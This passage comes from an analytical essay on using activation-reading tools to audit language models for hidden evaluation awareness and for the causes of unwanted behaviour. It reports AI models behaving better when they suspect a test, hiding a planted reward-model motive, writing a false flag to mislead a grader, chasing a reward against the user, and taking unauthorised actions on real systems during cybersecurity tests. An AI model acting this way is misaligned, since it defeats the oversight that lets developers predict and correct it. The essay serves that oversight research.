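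The doubt is greatest when the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, because it inherits everything the target has learned. In one of Anthropic's audits, NLA descriptions mentioned a fictitious study that the target had learned about in training and that did not appear in the NLA's own training texts. But the verbaliser began as a copy of that target, so the study could have come from the verbaliser's weights rather than from the activation. This possibility matters less to an auditor who only wants a lead to follow up than to someone who wants to know what the target was representing at a given token.

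A better test is to change the activation while keeping the verbaliser fixed. Anthropic did something like this when it steered Claude towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the verbaliser's descriptions changed in the expected direction.

### Oracles that learn not to report

A describer can also leave out information that it has. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. One would expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to become an expert at finding "leaf". In the setting where the effect was clearest, it became worse:

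| Oracle's training activations came from | Hidden word named exactly (%) |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 |
| A model hiding the same word | 35 |

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the opposite. A linear probe could still detect the hidden word inside the oracle, so the information had reached it. Undoing the oracle's training in a band of middle layers did the most to restore the word's probability in its answers.

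A likely explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in nearly all the training activations but was almost never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to disregard it. Bersia and Gaintseva studied one model and five words, and the effect was weaker when the target model had learned to refuse requests for the secret. Still, if auditors train an oracle on the suspect model's own activations as a precaution, the training might hide what they are looking for.

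### Confidence and cost

An oracle's answer would be easier to use if it came with a reliable level of confidence, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't train theirs to express uncertainty. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways to estimate it on four oracles, using models that hid one of 20 secret words. AUROC here shows how well each confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones:

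| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability the oracle gives its answer | 22–43 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43 | 0.72–0.89 |
| The oracle scores a list of all 20 words | 53–65 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and checking how often the answers agreed was much more informative. For a model hiding "blue", an oracle gave 100% confidence to both a right answer and a wrong one, but 75% of the repeated answers agreed with the right one and only 10% with the wrong one.

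Scoring a list of candidates worked best. In free text, the oracle often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which the list ruled out. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list, and must rely on repeated answers or on the answer's probability. Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, because an oracle that can't detect a particular word could miss it 20 times.

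Repeating questions also multiplies the computation needed for a method that already takes much more than a probe. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours on a newer one for a 70-billion-parameter model. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning stage of an NLA took a day and a half on 16 processors, or about 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

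Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million tokens of description at a single layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to read, and can miss a thought that shows up only at the tokens they skip. It makes sense to use descriptions to find what might be worth detecting, and then train a probe, which takes little compute, to detect it at every token.

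## Do activations show when a model believes it is being tested?

Developers use safety tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. The prediction fails if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and its effect on a test result is easy to write down:

measured rate = *s* × *m*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *m*₀

Here *s* is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *m*₁ is its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *m*₀ is its rate in the others. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80 of 100 runs and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the other 20. The measured rate is 2%, but users who give the model no reason to suspect a test would see 10%.

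Developers can discard the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test. If it writes this in 60 of the 80 runs where it suspects one, discarding them leaves 40 of the 100 runs. Two of those 40 contain misbehaviour, a rate of 5%, which is half the true figure. The model also suspects a test in 20 of the 40, but the transcripts don't show it, so researchers have looked for signs of suspicion in the activations.

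A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, warn that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it concludes that its answers have no real consequences. A test could then make the model look worse than it is.

### Suppressing suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

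When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it called the model its most aligned yet. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic had the same worry, because the model had become more likely to mention tests as training went on.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a search for the cause, in which researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared feature strengths in an early snapshot of the model with those in the finished version. On tests for misbehaviour, several of the features that strengthened the most were about fake or fictional content. One made words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely, and others responded to machine-generated text and to discussions of AI safety. Feature strengths barely changed on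 ordinary documents, so these features hadn't become stronger everywhere.

One set of tests consisted of synthetic honeypots, artificial scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. For these, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't have come from suspicions the model had already written down.

To find out whether these representations affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from 14 vectors, one at a time and at every token. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario". Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests much less often in the honeypots, but the effect on misbehaviour varied:

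| | Honeypots | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal runs that mention a test | Over 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour, normal runs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misbehaviour, most effective suppression | 8–9% | A few per cent | 0% |
| Misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 | About 11% | Over 40% | Not given |

With most of the vectors, the rate of misbehaviour in the honeypots was either zero or between 1% and 5%. The sabotage result is weak evidence of an effect, because a few per cent of 50 prompts is only one to three cases.

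In one honeypot, the model plays a company assistant that has leaked proprietary techniques to students. A scan is about to uncover the leak, but the model can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them, and its reply didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector that distinguishes testing from conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unverbalised awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also wrote no reasoning about the deletion, though it usually does when it misbehaves without steering, so the steering may just have made it think less carefully.

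Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour, so an arbitrary strong disturbance would probably not have had the same effect. This control is a better comparison for the ten chosen SAE features than for the four prompt-pair vectors, because the researchers did not adjust those four vectors to the same length.

The vectors might also represent more than evaluation awareness. Anthropic argues that this is unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour. I find this less convincing for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, since a model that is less alert to fraud might go along with a harmful request whether or not it suspects a test.

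The steering experiments also don't show how much the features matter when the model runs without steering. To check, the researchers ran an earlier snapshot of the model ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among the runs that didn't mention a test, the features' natural strength predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly, so differences in strength explain little of why the model misbehaves in some runs and not others.

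Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounts for part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Even when this awareness was suppressed most effectively, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. The suppression may have been incomplete, so this comparison could make Sonnet 4.5 look better than it is. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. When it misbehaved under suppression, it mostly did so by complying with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals, and recognising a test might remind it of its principles.

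### Measuring what Claude Opus 4.6 leaves unwritten

The Sonnet 4.5 experiments required researchers to choose vectors that might represent a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead looked for evaluation awareness in the written descriptions that an NLA produces from activations. For each transcript of Claude Opus 4.6, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and generated a description of the activation at each one. They then had a language model check the descriptions for evaluation awareness, and counted the transcript as aware if it flagged any of the 50.

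The grader had to separate descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a kind of task. For example, it counted "this is a safety evaluation context" as awareness, but not a description of a chemistry question in the style of an Indian exam. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

The researchers applied the NLA measure to seven alignment evaluations, which test for misbehaviour, and nine capability evaluations. On 10 of the 16, the model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, it never wrote that it suspected a test. Only on the blackmail evaluation did it write this in more than 5% of transcripts. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, Claude counted as aware in 16% of transcripts but never wrote that it suspected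 a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the model counted as aware in 26% of transcripts.

These figures need to be compared with real use, where the measure was below 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations and 4% on transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, Claude Code. The 4% was two transcripts out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that scores 6% is therefore not clearly above the Claude Code rate, but one that scores 26% is.

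The comparison is also stronger evidence that the grader is reliable than the 97% agreement is. If the 3% of disagreements were all false alarms and occurred at random, 78% of transcripts with 50 descriptions would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The rate on ordinary conversations is below 1%, so false alarms are far rarer there. They could still be more common on test transcripts, which contain more material that resembles a test.

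### Three ways to move a belief

We can't directly check the NLA's descriptions against what Opus 4.6 believed. Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure anxiety or intelligence, and one of their solutions is to change something that should affect the hidden quantity and see whether the measurement changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in three ways.

The researchers compared evaluations with real use because a model should suspect a test more often when it is being tested. They also included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. These conversations look more like alignment evaluations than ordinary chats do, so they make a harder comparison.

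Another was steering, in which the researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then added or subtracted the result at every layer. At a strength of 0.1, steering towards testing raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations and steering away lowered it, even on multiple-choice knowledge tests where the model never mentioned a test. In an earlier set of runs, they steered away from testing at several strengths on nine alignment evaluations. On six, the model showed almost no awareness to remove. On the other three, both written awareness and the NLA measure fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

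Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, one chemistry question asked the model to identify an unknown compound from a list of measurements. In the new version, a user has just made the compound in a lab and wants help working out which of four candidates it is. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, but some of the differences were within the noise, and on some evaluations the measure had started so low that it could hardly fall.

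Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unverbalised evaluation awareness. They claim only that the measure and the belief move in the same direction, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

The researchers prefer the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Asking would be much simpler, but it lets the model reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed at the time, and it relies on the model answering honestly. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe might also avoid both problems.

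### Could the measure be tracking something else?

All three results are also consistent with the NLA measure detecting the idea of a test, whether or not the model believed it was in one. Evaluations contain more test-like material than real conversations do, realistic rewording removes some of it, and steering adds the idea directly to the activations. The two Claude Code transcripts that counted as aware were both conversations about designing evaluations, so the model had good reason to represent the idea of a test without having any particular reason to think it was taking one.

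The verbaliser might also be making its own inferences, as verbalisers did in the tests with invented facts. If an activation represents an engineer, an affair and an imminent shutdown, the verbaliser could add that this looks like a safety test even if the target model hadn't inferred this. More realistic prompts would also make the verbaliser less likely to add it. The steering result is better evidence, but the researchers steered every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbaliser may have been describing the vector they added.

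On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA measure showed less awareness than the model's writing did, although a model that writes "this may be a test" must be representing a test somewhere. Sampling explains part of the gap. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the passage about a test was a small part of them, so 50 random tokens could easily miss it. But the researchers also found no awareness in the descriptions of tokens right beside that passage, which sampling can't explain. The NLA can evidently miss awareness even when researchers know where to look, so a low score is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

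The choice of 50 tokens matters as well. If a share *a* of a response's tokens have descriptions that show awareness, the chance that the transcript counts as aware is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of tokens sampled. With *a* at 1%, sampling 5 tokens gives about 5%, 50 tokens about 40%, and 200 tokens about 87%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

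The rule can even change which of two evaluations scores higher. Suppose that on one evaluation, a fifth of the transcripts show awareness at many tokens and the rest show none, while on another, every transcript shows it at 0.3% of tokens. With 50 tokens, the scores are 20% and 14%. With 200, they are 20% and 45%. It is safer to compare the same evaluation before and after a change, as in the steering and rewording experiments.

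### Recognising a benchmark

The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as evaluation awareness. But a model that has seen many SWE-bench problems in training could recognise another one without concluding that its behaviour is being watched. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified may therefore mostly reflect recognition of a familiar format. The 16% on destructive coding is more relevant to safety because that evaluation measures how the model behaves.

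Recognising a benchmark can still change what a model does. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Recognising the test didn't make the model more careful. For a safety test, the worrying belief is the more specific one that someone is checking whether the model will misbehave.

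### Newer Claude models

Some of Anthropic's tests were already hard to use because Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it suspected a test. In a passage from the model's system card that Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results for scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, partly because it expected that the model often suspected a test in the remaining runs without saying so.

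The suppression experiments became a regular part of Anthropic's audits and appear in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggested either that Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that asking whether a situation is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this with real users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), writes that testing which is right shouldn't be very hard. One way would be to check whether the same representations become active on real attempts at misuse.

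More frequent mentions of tests don't always mean that a model is more suspicious. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audits. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model worded them. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested in writing significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

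An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and relies too heavily on evaluators from the same model family, which may share the same assumptions. The NLA study also has this weakness, because Claude models described the activations, rewrote the prompts and judged how realistic the new versions were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

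By November 2026, Anthropic was using a broader measure. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how it works in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made:

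| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43 |

These percentages can't be compared with the NLA figures for Opus 4.6, which came from different transcripts and a different rule. The new measure is closer to what matters for safety, because recognising a benchmark's format isn't enough for a high score. But a judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment in which removing the awareness changes the choice. cheema mainly complains that the system card gives little or no indication of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. That leaves the difference between *m*₁ and *m*₀ unknown in the formula at the start of this section.

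A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1.

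The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also used no activations, so it shows what Fable 5.2 does when told about a test, not how often it suspects one unprompted. Fable 5.2 still exploited accidental scoring flaws in a task from a public benchmark.

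## Have these methods found the causes of unwanted behaviour?

Nobody can look up what Claude believed during a safety test, so there is no known answer for checking methods that claim to explain its behaviour. Researchers can create a case with a known answer by training a model to have a particular flaw. They then ask people who don't know about the flaw to find it.

### A model with a planted motive

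Developers train chat models partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a language model could learn to exploit them instead of trying to give good answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model like this a model organism.

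Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. During pretraining, when a model learns from general text, the model read invented documents about a study supposedly carried out at the University of Oxford. According to the study, all reward models share 52 preferences. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, and others weren't, such as disliking answers that tell people to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. It also acted on the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits.

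Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found its hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. Because there were so few teams, and weights and data were always provided together, the result doesn't show which kind of access mattered. Anthropic has since described a modest role for interpretability in its earlier experiments with this model, saying that the tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data responsible for it.

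Auditors can't count on finding such data in real cases. The harmful examples might be extremely rare, or the model's motive might come from the combined effect of many documents that each look harmless.

### The game repeated with automated auditors

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI agent as the auditor, which let them run it many times with different tools. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. The agent could always talk to the target model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the training data.

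The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text that included none of the invented documents. They did this because, in an earlier study, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data but failed with one trained on data without the Oxford documents. The successful SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the auditors search for incriminating text.

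To win, the agent's report had to establish that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Discovering that the target put chocolate in everything was not enough. The results depended on which training data the agent could search:

| Data the agent could search | Win rate without an NLA | Win rate with an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| Pretraining data only | Higher than with all the data | No improvement |
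| All the training data | Lower than with pretraining data only | Higher than without an NLA |

SAEs didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents reported no feature for the idea of reward-model bias itself.

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent prompted the target to show one of its quirks and then read the NLA's descriptions of the reply. Some of these descriptions labelled the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The NLA helped the agent connect a quirk to its cause but did little to help it find more quirks.

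A win rate of 12–15% is at least four times the rate without an NLA, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its runs. Running more audits would help up to a point. If ten runs were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. The real chance is probably lower, because runs with the same agent and tools probably miss the same things. Someone would also have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

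The success of plain text search weakens the argument that auditors need interpretability. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often looked for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues say that the NLA was almost a distraction from this strategy. Agents with all the data did worse because they seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there. Developers can run the same searches on their own training data. But the game probably overstates how well text search works, because the planted documents stated the cause explicitly, which real training data is much less likely to do.

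Earlier work also helped the researchers choose a layer for the NLA. They trained it on one just before the middle of the model, where that work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth the researchers used in their main tests on other Claude models, often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. An auditor who didn't already know the answer could easily have picked that layer and missed the cause. Training NLAs on several layers would reduce this risk, but each one takes a lot of computation.

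The scoring is also open to some doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using the earlier study's rules, which the researchers had extended to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until Opus agreed with them, then used those rules for every run. The change is reasonable, because the old rules undervalued reports that never found the training data. It also favours agents with an NLA, the tool that most readily produces evidence from inside the model. I doubt that this accounts for the whole gap between 3% and 12%, but a comparison under the old rules would show whether it does.

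### Why Claude answered in Russian

Nobody knows in advance what causes unwanted behaviour in a production model, so a proposed cause needs independent evidence. The best example so far comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied to English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Korean.

In one case, Opus replied in Russian to an English prompt that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have triggered the switch, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before that word, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". According to the descriptions, Opus had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, not English.

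Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the descriptions of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, for the names of languages. The descriptions named the language Opus would switch to well before it wrote anything in that language. They rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA wasn't just naming languages at random.

Because the inference appeared so early and on so little evidence, the researchers suspected a flaw in the training data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the answer in Russian, the model would have learned to infer a user's "real" language from faint signs. They searched the data and found such examples.

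This check is convincing because it doesn't depend on the NLA. The faulty examples are in the training set even if the verbaliser invents details. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they were the whole cause, but finding them already gave developers a specific problem to fix, where the activations had given only a vague impression.

The case also shows an advantage of descriptions that don't depend on a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question for an activation oracle that would have led them to the same idea.

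### Reporting 491 when the tool returned 492

While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. Its instructions said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but they also told it to report results accurately.

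Opus might have intended to deceive the user, or it might have worked out the answer itself and trusted that result. The NLA's descriptions supported the second explanation, suggesting that Opus had calculated 491 before it called the tool and later returned to that number. References to deception and to an incorrect result appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

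They checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still reading the problem. When it wrote its answer, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's 492. The graph is useful support because it doesn't rely on a language model's description of an activation. A further test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether Opus then reported 492.

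The evidence that Opus had already calculated the answer is much stronger than the evidence that it did not mean to mislead the user. The graph supports the claim about the calculation but provides little evidence about intent. The conclusion about intent depends on the NLA not mentioning deception at earlier tokens, and an NLA can miss things, as it did on the blackmail evaluation.

### Writing for a grader

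In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the NLA's output suggested that the model was reasoning about how its work would be graded. During training, the model was told to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The NLA's output referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote nothing about this.

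A reader can see from the code alone that the variable is false. The NLA's description adds a purpose, which is the hardest part to check. The verbaliser could have guessed the purpose, as most people would, from an activation that represented both the macro and the false claim. The description is plausible, and it would matter a great deal if Mythos Preview often reasoned like this in training. But the evidence for this one transcript is weaker than in the Russian case, because no faulty data or second method supports it.

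The researchers studied the same kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a toy problem. The user asked for a random odd number from 0 to 100, while the system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. Without the formula, Opus always gave an odd number. With it, Opus nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. According to the NLA, the activations represented that even numbers earned the reward, that this might be an alignment test and that both options were still under consideration.

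Removing the formula shows, without any use of activations, that the formula causes the even answers. The NLA helped with a narrower question, whether the model responds to the formula as a reward or just to the mention of even numbers. In the earlier steering experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text led to more odd answers, which suggests that the model responds to the reward. The researchers added the vector at only one token of the system prompt, the bracket that closes the formula, and Opus still replied with a number every time, so the change didn't come from a general breakdown. Larger rewards in the formula also produced more even answers, which fits this explanation.

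Small changes to the prompt and tiny numerical differences in how the model ran changed how often Opus gave even numbers. The result also failed to replicate on the public API, which outside developers use to access Claude. The experiment shows that an NLA can identify a cause of a model's behaviour under particular conditions, but it is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 commonly pursues rewards against users' wishes.

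### Activations in the incident investigations

Real incidents are harder to explain than toy problems or planted flaws. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and in its first report, in July, Anthropic said the model believed this. Anthropic later withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. Reading the model's activations might show whether it believed what it wrote.

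Most of the useful evidence came from other experiments. The researchers questioned the model at different points in the transcript, changed the evidence in front of it and ran it again:

| What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|
| Showed each tool output separately to a fresh copy of the model | It judged 79% to come from real systems, compared with 1% in the original reasoning |
| Added signs that the target was real, at one decision point | Statements that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45% |
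| Stated outright that the target was real | The model no longer took the harmful action by its original route |
| Reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |

Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let it carry on. The reminder experiment suggests this happened partly because, once the model was pursuing a plan, its own recent activity influenced it more than an instruction to stop. Anyone who could edit the transcript and run the model again could have obtained all these results without access to its activations.

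Anthropic used NLAs and a method called the template lens, or T-lens, to look for differences between the model's written claims and its internal state. The T-lens scores a word by comparing an activation with the average activation just before that word in a large body of text. It resembles the averaged word vectors that Anthropic tested alongside the J-lens. Since NLAs confabulate and the T-lens gives only single words, the researchers looked for cases where the two agreed.

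For Mythos 5, these methods "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. They also weakly suggested that an unreleased research model involved in another incident had rationalised the evidence to continue. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions the most, because its researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is an odd position when the written reasoning is itself in doubt, and Anthropic notes that interpretability has the advantage of not relying on what a model says about itself, but it is an honest judgement of how reliable the tools are now.

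The follow-up answers were also inconsistent. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when told that outside observers wouldn't see its answer. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite some chance of harm, it withdrew its earlier admission in 56% of cases. At least some of these answers can't have been accurate reports of what the model believed, so a reliable way to read its beliefs from its activations would have been valuable.

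Anthropic also looked for the origin of this biased reasoning in its training data, but had less success than in the Russian case and found no definitive root cause. Examples of biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training continued, so the training tasks probably didn't reward it directly. In a separate test, adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, which helps developers treat the problem but doesn't explain its origin.

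Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. This strengthens the case for monitoring activations, which wouldn't depend on the model's written account. Such monitoring might still fail, since the activation readings in this incident were weak even when researchers knew exactly what they were looking for.

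A separate investigation covered tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Many runs of the same kind of test should make proposed causes easier to check, because whatever caused the unsanctioned actions should be absent or weaker in the other 34 runs. The earlier incidents offered much less to compare, since three of the four consisted of a single run.

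### Why two teams changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was no longer aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which would mean explaining a model's whole computation in terms of parts that people can understand. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they were disappointed by the progress that they and others had made towards this goal.

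They list several obstacles. Concepts may be spread across layers as well as within them. Dictionaries such as SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Components often compensate for one another, which makes ablation experiments harder to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, call tools and take many turns, so even a complete account of how a model computes one token would explain only a small part of its behaviour.

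The DeepMind team now chooses "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and are related to a larger safety goal. Examples are the auditing game with the planted motive and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

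The team's own work on SAEs helped persuade it. It spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress largely by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations with few features. Reconstruction improved, but it was unclear what the improvement meant, and the team learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with probes described earlier. It still regards SAEs as a powerful way to discover the unexpected, citing their use to extract a hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' later results weaken that example, because their SAEs didn't help auditors find the hidden goal when the SAEs' training data lacked the planted documents.

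The DeepMind team's main illustration is Anthropic's attempt to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Simple steering worked better there than more complex methods, as Nanda (2025) also points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers didn't need to understand most of what was happening inside the model. This is a fair point about methods, but the team goes too far when it says that the original tests were measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment. Anthropic concluded that such awareness explained only part of the model's improvement.

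Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later, in its update of 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they apply what they learn to new situations.

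The DeepMind team stressed disappointing progress, whereas Lindsey begins with why people want explanations of models' behaviour. Models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading transcripts may catch less unwanted behaviour. Claude and other systems have also caused real incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey cites both of Anthropic's incident assessments as examples of work in which its team has invested heavily. But activations could provide only weak evidence in the assessment of the four incidents, so the two assessments are better evidence that investigators need such tools than that the tools are ready.

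### The case for full reverse-engineering

The pragmatic approach suits a question such as "Why did Claude answer in Russian?" because researchers can use a partial reading to form a hypothesis and then look for evidence elsewhere. The approach is much less suited to showing that a model has no hidden motive.

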